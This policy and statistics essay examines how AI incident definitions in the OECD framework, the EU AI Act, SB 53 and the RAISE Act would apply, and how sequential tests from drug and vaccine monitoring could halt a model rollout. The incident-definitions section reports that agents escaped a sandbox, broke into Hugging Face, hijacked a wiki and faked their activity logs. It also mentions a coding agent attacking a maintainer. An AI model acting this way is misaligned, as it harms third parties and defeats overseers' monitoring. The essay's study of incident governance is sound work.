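Several other bodies have built on the definition of an AI incident from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares it with competing definitions. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It sets no minimum size for the harm, so a minor injury counts. It calls an event that could have caused harm but didn't an "AI hazard", and it has a separate, stricter definition of a serious incident.

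The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit a report, has broader criteria. Its editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated". They can include a news story that blames a chatbot for a suicide before a doctor or a court has reached a conclusion. This standard suits a collection meant for learning about possible harms, but a developer that used it to decide when to halt a rollout could have to withdraw a model over an unfounded accusation.

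The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", for events that must be reported by law. Article 3(49) covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry had criticised this.

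The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) fills some of the gaps. For health, the Commission adapted a list from medical-device rules that resembles the US criteria for a serious adverse event. Harm to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its purpose. Disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a two-day blackout that caused no physical damage would not qualify unless it also killed or seriously injured someone. The Act doesn't require a breach of rights to be serious, but the Commission would count only significant, large-scale interference.

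California's legislators set a much higher bar in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. The law covers frontier models, which it defines by the large amount of computing used to train them. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
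- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

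The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, adopts the same definition and thresholds. It adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version set the threshold at 100 people.

### Reporting deadlines

The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets out the deadlines in the current text of the EU AI Act for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit. Providers must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts infrastructure or involves law-breaking that harms people across several member states. National authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures, which under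 EU product law can include ordering a withdrawal.

A general-purpose chatbot will usually come under a different rule. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen days for serious harm, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

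SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York has the same 24-hour rule but allows 72 hours instead of 15 days, starting when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. Neither state's reporting rules require the developer to stop running the model.

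### One intrusion under each definition

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody died or was injured.

The AI Incident Database's definition plainly covers the intrusion. The OECD's probably does too, and it includes harm from an AI system's development, so it can apply even though OpenAI was still testing one of the models. Someone would have to decide whether the break-in harmed property, which would make it an incident, or was only a hazard. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states that the models imposed "a real cost on an uninvolved third party", which would make it an incident. Neither the database nor the OECD can require anyone to report it.

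The EU AI Act may not have required anyone to report the intrusion. It caused no serious harm of the kinds listed in Article 3(49), unless the damage to Hugging Face's systems was much worse than the companies have disclosed. Article 55 duties also begin only once a model is on the market, and TNW reported that the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never released. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to the Act's exemption for testing before a product reaches the market. OpenAI filed an EU report on a separate incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, but nobody has explained which obligation it was meeting.

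At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, so only the fourth, deception, could have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and Arnold and Llerena point out that this one was designed to measure hacking. They thought the hardest condition to meet was that the incident must show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

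In July, Arnold and Llerena also couldn't tell from public information whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local later reported that METR's investigation in late August found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case for deception, but OpenAI's 15 days to report had run out by then. Arnold and Llerena object to the law's design for this reason. A developer must establish whether a model deceived it and how much the risk has grown before it knows whether it must report, but reports are supposed to supply that kind of information.

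| Definition | Does it cover events that caused no harm? | Reporting deadline | Does it cover the Hugging Face intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD "AI incident" | No, these are "AI hazards" | None | Probably |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, if harm nearly occurred | None | Yes |
| EU "serious incident" | Mostly not | 2, 10 or 15 days for high-risk systems; "without undue delay" for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Probably not |
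| SB 53 "critical safety incident" | Only some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No, according to state officials |
| RAISE Act, same term | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Same test, but not yet in force |

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

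### Harm that passes through a user's choices

Better drafting could fix some of these differences, but others come from the nature of the harm. Suppose the assistant with 100 million users tells a man he can stop taking his blood thinner, and a week later he has a stroke. He made the decision himself. He may have asked because he already wanted to stop, and he might have found the same advice on a web forum.

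The European Commission's draft treats an AI system as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The draft includes indirect causes, such as a faulty scan analysis that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, but excludes incidents that result from users' own unexpected errors. The man's lawyer would say that people predictably trust chatbots about medicine, while the developer's lawyer would say that the assistant told the man to see a doctor. SB 53 gives developers another defence by excluding risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form.

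Trial staff avoid this argument because they don't judge cause until they can compare the groups. The legal definitions require someone to judge the cause of a single case first, with nothing to compare it to. The AI Incident Database is closer to the trial method because it requires only that an AI system be implicated, but its editors don't have a control group either. A developer in the middle of a staged rollout has one, so it could record every stroke that users of either version mention after asking about medicines, without deciding whether the assistant caused any of them.

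### Harm spread thinly over many people

Suppose bad medical advice causes the rare serious harm in the earlier example, which affects one user in ten million each week. In the year after full release, it would harm about 520 people, roughly ten times the number in SB 53's threshold. The developer would still have nothing to report under that heading, because the harm doesn't come from a single incident and bad medical advice isn't one of the three kinds of model behavior that can create a catastrophic risk under the law.

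In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe a "standing condition", a low-level harm that continues across a large population and is even harder to report because it involves no single event. They cite an OpenAI disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They also cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models, which found severe "disempowerment potential", meaning that the model could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, in fewer than one in 1,000. That share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

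Gomez and colleagues treat standing conditions as harms that are already happening, but these figures don't establish that. Some of the 500,000 people would have shown the same signs without ChatGPT, and the disclosure covers one week's users with no comparison group. The figures do suggest monitoring the share of users who show these signs. If the new version raised that share from 0.07% to 0.1%, 30,000 more people among 100 million would show them, though each conversation could still look unremarkable.

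### Disagreements about what counts as harm

Reviewers can agree on what a chatbot wrote and still disagree about whether it harmed anyone. A joke about a religion will offend some users and amuse others, so a developer that counts offence as harm has to choose whose reaction matters. An assistant that persuades a smoker to quit may use the same techniques as one that persuades him to buy a subscription, so a developer that counts manipulation as harm has to decide when persuasion becomes wrong.

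Emotional dependence is even harder to classify as harm. A widower who talks to the assistant for two hours every evening may be lonelier because of it, or the conversations may be the best part of his day. The European Commission's draft counts a serious psychological disease as harm if it impairs someone's day-to-day functioning. This test is workable, but the widower would not meet it if he still shops, cooks and sees his doctor, even if he no longer calls his daughter.

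Researchers have tried to organise AI harms into taxonomies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US policy research group, separates tangible harms, which involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible ones. The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The AI Incident Database hosts both taxonomies because its founders assumed that reasonable people could classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied either taxonomy to all of its incidents.

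Sidhu and colleagues think several taxonomies may be useful because they answer different questions, whereas conflicting legal definitions cause friction. Using several taxonomies is reasonable for a library of incidents. With a stopping criterion, however, moving a conversation from "self-harm" to "other distress" can change whether a rollout continues, so the developer would have to choose one taxonomy before the rollout and keep to it.

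### Where one incident ends and the next begins

Sidhu and colleagues describe deciding when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of the same failure count once or many times, as unsolved problems. These decisions change the count used in a stopping criterion. In the earlier self-harm example, the new version's 40 cases were exactly twice the number expected from the old version's per-user rate, which was enough to require a rollback. Suppose 12 of the 40 came from one distressed person in one week. If reviewers count that person once, there are 29 cases and the rollout continues (assuming the old version's cases all came from different people).

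Records of past incidents are also inconsistent. At the peak of one episode, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented. The AI Incident Database has one entry for that whole episode and four for a set of Russian influence campaigns. Gomez and colleagues reuse one of those four entries for a different incident in their study.

The boundary of an incident also matters for SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people in a single incident. Suppose a model gives expert help to someone who makes a chemical weapon and uses it in thirty attacks that each kill two people. The 60 deaths cross the threshold if the model's help counts as the incident, but not if each attack counts as a separate one.

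### Testing a set of criteria on real incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether written criteria would pick out the incidents that deserve attention. They drew on AI laws and on rules from public health, finance and other fields to build a sequence of eight criteria:

1. whether AI was a causal factor;
2. whether the incident falls outside the scope, as military uses often do;
3. whether it belongs to a short list that needs immediate escalation, such as theft of weights, loss of control, or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
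4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case assessors judge the group together;
5. what kind of harm occurred, and whether it was at least "severe", the fourth of five levels;
6. whether containing it requires cooperation between countries;
7. whether permanent damage in one country affects others;
8. whether it was a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere.

Assessors escalate an incident if it needs international coordination, issue an alert if other countries should know about it, or discard it. These decisions have higher stakes than a rollout decision, so a discarded incident might still justify the developer halting its rollout.

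The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, then varied the details to see when the result would change. Five incidents escalated: a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, the Grok images, psychological harm to chatbot users, the Russian influence campaigns, and an effort to plant disinformation in AI training data. Two produced alerts. In one, researchers found an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

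The assessors discarded the other three. One was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Another was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets, which was out of scope. The third was an allegation that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. In that case AI could have detected the danger but didn't cause it. The last two cases involved lethal violence, but the assessors discarded them before grading severity.

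Gomez and colleagues found that the criteria worked reliably on sudden, severe incidents in which the AI's role was clear. They had the most trouble with psychological harm. Severity scales have levels for injury and financial loss, but none that fit distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. On the written scale, the Grok images and the harm to chatbot users each reached level 3 in several categories but no higher in any, and the scale offers no way to combine categories. Yet both incidents escalated by passing the severity test once assessors had grouped the cases. The assessors seem to have relied on their own judgement that the total harm was severe.

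From this exercise and their reading of the laws, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead to under-detection:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer may see its model help with a weapon but never learn what the user did next. Under the WHO's rules, by contrast, countries must report a single case of smallpox.
- **Judging each incident alone.** Thousands of minor cases with the same cause never add up to a serious one.
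- **Using legal thresholds that nobody can measure.** A developer can't monitor its logs for a "breach of obligations intended to protect fundamental rights" until someone works out what that looks like in a conversation. SB 53's numbers are easy to measure but miss moderate harm, such as a breach that causes documented distress to 10,000 people.
- **Looking for events when the harm is continuous.** If a standing harm counts as an incident, the alarm never stops, and if it doesn't, the alarm never sounds.

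The study supports the patterns as a diagnosis but can't measure how much the laws miss. The researchers chose ten incidents to cover different risks, so the sample isn't representative. They also applied their own criteria to each incident rather than the EU and California laws. They acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results.

### Whether a few narrow harms would be enough to start

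A developer can choose triggers for halting a rollout without a complete theory of harm, just as trial investigators counted deaths without agreeing on how to compare pain with nausea. Almost everyone would accept that a rollout should stop if the model gives someone usable help with a biological weapon or if a thief takes its weights, and developers could commit to those triggers now. Legislators in California and New York have already agreed on one definition, and Arnold and Llerena report that Illinois uses it too.

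Gomez and colleagues say that agreed definitions and data must come before triggers. Their results suggest that this holds for ongoing harms but much less for sudden, severe ones, which their criteria handled well. For example, a developer can respond to one confirmed theft of model weights without knowing the baseline rate of such thefts.

But a short list can still set the bar too high. Arnold and Llerena argue that under a law covering only mass casualties or enormous losses, the government would learn little that it wouldn't learn anyway. The problem is worse for a halt, because a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries can't protect the first 50 people. A more useful list would name a few kinds of event that trigger a halt the first time one occurs, even if no one has been hurt. SB 53 includes theft of model weights, but only after a death or injury.

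A short list of named AI harms is also a narrower endpoint than death, because it will catch only the harms its writers thought of. Using death as an endpoint let the CAST investigators detect an effect that almost nobody expected.

For flattery, dependence and other disputed harms, a developer can write its own definition before the rollout, apply it to both versions and set the increase that would trigger a halt. People who disagree about whether flattery is harmful can still agree that the new version flatters users twice as often as the old one. Gomez and colleagues warn that if developers set their own baselines, those baselines will diverge without anyone examining the differences. This is a serious problem for a regulator comparing companies, but it matters much less when a company compares two versions of its own model.

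Any short list will also need revising. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the list of reportable incidents only after the summer's hacks, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reported.

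## How a threshold works on data that are still coming in

Once a developer has defined the harm it will count, it has to decide how big a difference between the new and old versions should halt the rollout. As in a clinical trial, the count keeps changing, and both waiting for all the data and checking constantly carry risks. Statisticians who work on drug trials and vaccine safety have developed several ways to check early while limiting false alarms.

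### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose the two versions of the assistant are equally safe, and the developer compares them once, at the end of the month. It rolls back if chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed less than 5% of the time, so it has a 5% chance of rolling back a harmless version. If it compares the versions after each fifth of the data arrives and applies the same standard every time, its chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. With ten looks it is 19%, and with fifty, 32%. A developer that kept looking forever as data came in would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

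Five unrelated tests at the 5% level would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. These looks overlap because each one includes all the earlier data, so a result that falls just short of the threshold at the second look will often fall just short at the third too.

Tracking many kinds of harm also raises the chance of a false alarm. A developer that tracked 20 unrelated harms and applied the 5% standard to each would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if it checked the data only once.

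### Boundaries for a planned number of looks

Statisticians call a trial's total risk of a false alarm alpha, and usually set it at 5%. A stopping boundary divides that 5% among the planned looks. The table shows three common boundaries for a trial with five looks. Each figure is the p-value needed to stop. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data, so a smaller figure means stronger evidence is needed.

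| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 | about 0.05 |

Pocock's boundary makes it easiest to stop early, but a trial that finishes with a p-value of 0.03 fails, even though it would have succeeded without the early looks. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary makes stopping at the first look almost impossible and keeps the final threshold close to the usual 5%. The Haybittle-Peto boundary is simpler and uses one very strict threshold for every look before the last.

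Tong, Nelson and colleagues (2016) used the Haybittle-Peto rule in *CAMERA2*, their plan for a trial of two antibiotic treatments for a dangerous bloodstream infection. The board would look at the data once, after 220 patients or two years, and stop the trial if deaths within 90 days differed between the groups with a p-value of 0.001 or less. If 22 of 110 patients had died in one group, about 45 deaths among 110 patients in the other would have met this threshold.

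The board stopped CAMERA2 early, after 352 of the planned 440 patients, because of kidney damage rather than deaths. About 23% of patients on the combined antibiotics had acute kidney injury, against 6% on standard treatment. Tong and colleagues had listed kidney injury as a secondary outcome because small studies had suggested a risk. They gave the board no numerical threshold for it and instead told the board to consider whether any significant safety issue made it unethical to continue.

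All three boundaries work best when the looks happen on schedule. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets developed in the 1980s, lets a board look when it likes. The investigators decide in advance how much of the 5% the board may have used by the time a given share of the data has arrived. When a third of the data is in, the board will have used about 0.07 percentage points of the 5% under a plan modelled on O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, and about 2.3 under one modelled on Pocock's.

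Hansen, Pellicer and colleagues (2019), in *Detailed statistical analysis plan for the SafeBoosC III trial*, chose Lan-DeMets boundaries for a study of brain-oxygen monitoring in extremely premature babies. They planned one look at the data after a third of the babies had joined and left the timing of any others to the monitoring committee. This flexible timing would suit a rollout, because a developer can't predict how quickly conversations will accumulate. However, if the board chooses its next look because the last result was nearly significant, the real risk of a false alarm will exceed 5%.

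### Why boundaries for harm are often looser

A trial can have separate boundaries for stopping because a treatment works and stopping because it hurts people. CAMERA2 used the same standard for both. *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Damiani, Berwanger and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial, ART, that had a boundary only for harm. ART tested whether doctors could save patients with severe lung failure by using high ventilator pressure to reopen collapsed parts of the lungs. An independent committee would review the data after 172 deaths and again after 344, and would consider stopping the trial if the new method increased deaths with a p-value below 0.01.

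The investigators gave three reasons for not stopping early for benefit. Trials that stop early for benefit tend to overestimate it, doctors shouldn't use a new treatment without clear evidence that it helps, and an early stop might leave too little evidence to change what doctors do.

These reasons don't apply to harm in the same way. Patients need strong evidence before they abandon a treatment that works for one that might work better, but weaker evidence is enough to avoid an unproven treatment that seems to be killing people. But a looser boundary for harm means abandoning some good treatments after an unlucky start. Early data can also be wrong, as in CAST, where 3 sudden deaths against 19 became 10 against 22 after staff searched for missing reports.

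Even ART's looser boundary did not stop the trial of a harmful treatment early. The committee recommended continuing after both looks. When the trial finished, 55.3% of patients on the new method had died within 28 days, against 49.3% on the usual one (p = 0.041, just below the final threshold of 0.042). If the new method raised the death rate by about a fifth throughout, the trial had only about a one-in-four chance of crossing the boundary at the second look.

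The investigators had reacted much faster when three patients on the new method had cardiac arrests and were resuscitated. They judged that acid build-up in the blood had probably caused two of the arrests and a collapse in circulation the third. They considered all three possibly related to the treatment. After consulting the committee, they lowered the maximum pressure, starting with the 556th patient. They could do this without a statistical test because they had a plausible mechanism for each case.

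Monitors can also use a Bayesian rule, which estimates the probability that a treatment is harmful. *Efficacy of inhaled HYdrogen on neurological outcome following BRain Ischemia* (Tamura, Hayashida and colleagues, 2017) describes one planned for HYBRID II, a trial of hydrogen gas for people in a coma after cardiac arrest. Before seeing any data, the statisticians would treat every possible death rate as equally likely in each group. After 100 patients, they would update the estimates using the observed deaths. The trial would meet its stopping criterion if the probability of a higher death rate on hydrogen was at least 98.75%. With 50 patients in each group and 20 deaths on the control gas, 30 deaths on hydrogen would give a probability of about 97.8%, and the trial would continue. With 32 deaths on hydrogen, the probability would be about 99.3%, enough to meet the criterion. The trial enrolled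 only 73 patients before the pandemic ended recruitment, so the committee never reached the 100-patient analysis.

An AI developer has an even better reason to use a looser boundary for harm, because it can usually go back to a working older version.

### Tests that allow a look at any time

Most people who use a new vaccine receive it after the trials have ended, and monitors get new health records every week. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain why monitoring at this stage needs different methods from a trial. A slight delay in finding a harm affects relatively few patients in a trial but everyone using the product after release, so finding the harm a few weeks sooner can matter more than keeping the study short. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot at full release.

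The oldest method for continuous checking is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It asks how much better the data fit one specific increase in risk than they fit no increase at all. For rare events, the calculation is:

LLR = c ln r − (r − 1)μ

Here c is the number of events so far, μ is the number expected at the old rate, and r is the increase the test is designed to detect, so r = 2 means a doubling. The monitors raise an alarm if the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) rises above an upper limit, conclude that there is no such increase if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keep collecting data. If they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real doubling, the limits are 2.89 and −2.25.

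Suppose the assistant's old version causes one confirmed serious event per 100,000 conversations. The new version has had a million conversations, so the old rate predicts 10 events, but reviewers have confirmed 20. If the developer is testing for a doubling of the rate, the LLR is 20 ln 2 − 10 = 3.86, which is above the upper limit. If the developer had tested for a fivefold increase, the LLR would be 20 ln 5 − 40 = −7.8, and the developer would have concluded that the new version was fine.

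Monitors rarely know in advance how large an increase to expect. Kulldorff and colleagues solved this in 2011 with the maximised SPRT, or MaxSPRT, which uses whichever increase fits the data best. That is the number of events divided by the number expected, and the formula becomes:

LLR = μ − c + c ln(c/μ)

The result is 3.86 again, because 20 events where 10 were expected is exactly a doubling. But the developer now needs a higher threshold, because choosing the best-fitting increase makes any chance excess look more impressive. The threshold also depends on how long the developer plans to monitor, which it must decide at the start. Kulldorff and Silva reprint the 2011 thresholds for a 5% risk of a false alarm:

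| Planned length of monitoring | Expected events by the end | Threshold | Do 20 events where 10 were expected raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million conversations | 10 | 3.47 | Yes |
| 2 million | 20 | 3.63 | Yes |
| 6 million | 60 | 3.856 | Yes, barely |
| 8 million | 80 | 3.91 | No |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 4.32 | No |

In the last two rows, a 21st event would be enough to cross the threshold. Planning to monitor a hundred times longer therefore raises the threshold by only one event at this point, but a developer that changed the planned length after seeing 20 events could determine whether those events crossed it.

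Daily checks would usually catch a real doubling sooner. Kulldorff and Silva calculated that if monitoring continues until 20 events are expected, the test detects a doubling 92% of the time. When it does, detection takes about 700,000 conversations on average, the number in which 7 events would be expected. The test detects a 50% increase only 45% of the time. To detect that increase 98% of the time, the developer would have to monitor 10 million conversations, enough for 100 expected events.

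The standard test can raise an alarm after a single event. Under the 2-million-conversation plan, this would happen if the event came in the first 900 conversations. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three events before any alarm lets monitors use a lower threshold afterwards, and they suggest a minimum of three to six. With a minimum of three, the test with 20 expected events detects a true doubling of the event rate more often (94% of the time) and slightly sooner. Under the 8-million-conversation plan, the threshold falls from 3.91 to 3.66, so the assistant's 20 events would raise an alarm after all.

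Monitors have tried these tests on known harms. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, a 2012 review, describes an SPRT analysis of US health records that detected an increase in a dangerous bowel obstruction after 2,589 doses of a rotavirus vaccine. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes a recent study that used MaxSPRT monthly to compare rates of illness after vaccination with background rates.

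Software companies have a similar problem when they release an update and engineers watch its error rate on a dashboard. Optimizely, which sells A/B testing software, and Netflix have both used anytime-valid tests, which keep the risk of a false alarm below a set level however often anyone looks and however long they continue. One version averages the evidence over many possible increases instead of choosing the best-fitting one:

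E = ∫₁^∞ e^((1 − r)μ) r^c w(r) dr

The developer chooses the weights w(r), which add up to 1, before the rollout. If the new version is no worse than the old one, the average value of E never exceeds 1, so by a theorem of Jean Ville the chance of E ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore halt whenever E reaches 20 and never has to choose an end date.

Weights of e^−(r − 1) favour small increases, and the average increase under them is a doubling. With these weights, 20 events where 10 were expected give an E of 19.6. The developer would have to continue, but a 21st event would raise E to about 37. The same kinds of test could monitor user complaints, though it would be less clear what the count means.

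### When the expected number is wrong

These calculations all assume the developer knows that the old version would have caused 10 events. MaxSPRT treats the old rate as exact, but the developer has only an estimate. If it counted 10 events in a million conversations with the old version, the true rate could easily be 50% higher. If the old rate is known exactly and the new version is equally safe, the new version will produce 20 or more events by chance about once in 290 attempts. If the developer instead compares counts from an equal number of conversations with each version, and the two equally safe versions produce 30 events in total, at least 20 of them will fall on the new version about once in 20 attempts.

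A conditional version of MaxSPRT takes this uncertainty into account, and its LLR depends on how much data the developer has for the old version:

| Record of the old version | LLR for 20 events in a million conversations |
|---|---|
| 10 events in 1 million conversations | 1.70 |
| 50 events in 5 million | 3.07 |
| 1,000 events in 100 million | 3.81 |
| Rate known exactly | 3.86 |

Silva and Maro (2026) report in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* that statisticians prefer the conditional test when the comparison group is less than five times the size of the group they plan to monitor. At the 1% stage, the assistant's old version has 99 times as many users as the new one, so the correction makes little difference. It matters more for a product with few users or a rare harm that the developer has only just started counting.

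More data won't fix a biased comparison. The people who built the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors vaccines through health records, tested their system on two types of whooping cough vaccine. Earlier trials suggested that the newer type caused fewer seizures, but the system showed the opposite. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* explains that recorded seizure rates had changed over time, most likely because the clinics had become better at collecting data. Similarly, if an AI developer improved its harm-detection software during a rollout, the new version could seem more dangerous than the old one simply because the software caught more of its failures.

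Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, measured this kind of bias in a study of the 2009 swine flu vaccine. They compared people who had received the vaccine with patients from the previous year on 93 outcomes that no one believed the vaccine affected, such as a bruised toe. An unbiased comparison would raise false alarms for about 5% of these outcomes. The researchers estimated how far the results typically strayed from zero effect and raised the threshold to allow for it.

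| Correction | False alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| For repeated looks only (MaxSPRT) | 18.3% |
| For bias only | 10.8% |
| For both | 5.4% |

Correcting for bias helped more than correcting for repeated looks. A second method, which compared each person's health soon after vaccination with their health at other times, had little bias and raised false alarms 4.3% of the time without correction. Schuemie and colleagues found in simulations that correcting for bias often makes the test miss more real harms. The correction also relies on the chosen outcomes having the same kinds of bias as the monitored harm, an assumption they call "a leap of faith".

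Random assignment would give the assistant's developer a fair comparison during the early stages. If the first users are volunteers or paying customers, or if the developer has to compare the new version with last season's records, it could use the same method, picking topics that a new model shouldn't affect, such as broken arms, and checking whether the rates at which users mention them differ too.

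A later correction to the data can also undermine an alarm that was justified at the time. In an example from Silva and Maro, monitors compare the 28 days after vaccination with the following 56, so if the vaccine is harmless, each event has a 1 in 3 chance of falling in the first period. The chance that the first four events all fall there is then 1 in 81, which is low enough to raise an alarm under their plan. If a doctor later corrects a date and one event moves to the second period, the chance of at least three in the first period is 1 in 9, which is too high for an alarm. Monitors often freeze the data they have already analysed, even if some of it proves wrong. Silva and Maro propose planning for a limited number of corrections by using stricter thresholds and monitoring for longer. A chatbot developer would need to do this if it acted on flagged conversations before reviewers had finished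 checking them.

### What a count of zero can show

A developer will often find no serious events during the first stage of a rollout. By the rule of three, if there are no events in n uses, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. The rule comes from the probability of seeing no events, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each use has risk p. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives a p of almost exactly 3/n when n is large.

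If the new version's 1 million users hold ten conversations each in the first week and nobody comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10 million conversations. At full release, with a billion conversations a week, that would mean 300 serious events a week. The 3 in 10 million limit assumes the developer hears about every case. If it hears about only one in ten, the limit is ten times higher.

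Counting is no use against rare catastrophes. Suppose the new version would help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack once in every 10 billion conversations. To be 95% confident that the risk was lower than that, the developer would need 30 billion conversations with no attack. This would take 58 years at the 1% stage. At full release it would take about seven months, and the developer should expect three attacks in that time.

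The calculation also treats conversations as independent. But someone who wants to build a weapon will keep rephrasing the request until something works, and may then tell others how to do it, so a billion ordinary conversations without harm are weak evidence of what that person could achieve. For this kind of harm, the developer needs a pre-harm trigger, a rule for acting on a dangerous finding without waiting for injury or loss.

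### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA recommended that clinics pause the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six cases of blood clots among the about 6.8 million people who had received it in the US. The six were women aged 18 to 48 with clots in the veins that drain the brain and low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form, and one of them had died.

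Six brain clots were less than one per million doses, and such clots also happen without any vaccine. Estimates of the usual rate range from about 2 to 16 per million people a year, so about half a case to four cases would be normal among 6.8 million people over two weeks. Six cases would therefore have been fairly weak evidence against the vaccine.

Researchers later found that before the pandemic only about one in twelve patients with these brain clots had a low platelet count, so the expected number of cases with both was at most about a third of a case. For six cases where 0.34 were expected, the MaxSPRT formula gives an LLR of about 11.5, far above every threshold in the 2011 table.

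That figure is somewhat unfair because it uses a definition that fits the cases doctors had already found, and almost any cluster looks extraordinary if investigators define it narrowly enough afterwards. But European regulators had already linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which used a similar design, so US officials had reason to look for it before they judged the six cases.

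The pause gave the agencies time to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this condition worse, and it prompted doctors to report more cases. Ten days into the pause, the agencies had confirmed 15 cases, all in women, among about 8 million vaccinated people. The rate was about 7 per million doses among women aged 18 to 49, compared with 0.9 among older women. The CDC's advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination, and the agencies lifted the pause and added a warning. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who couldn't take another Covid-19 vaccine or would otherwise go without one.

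### False halts and late halts

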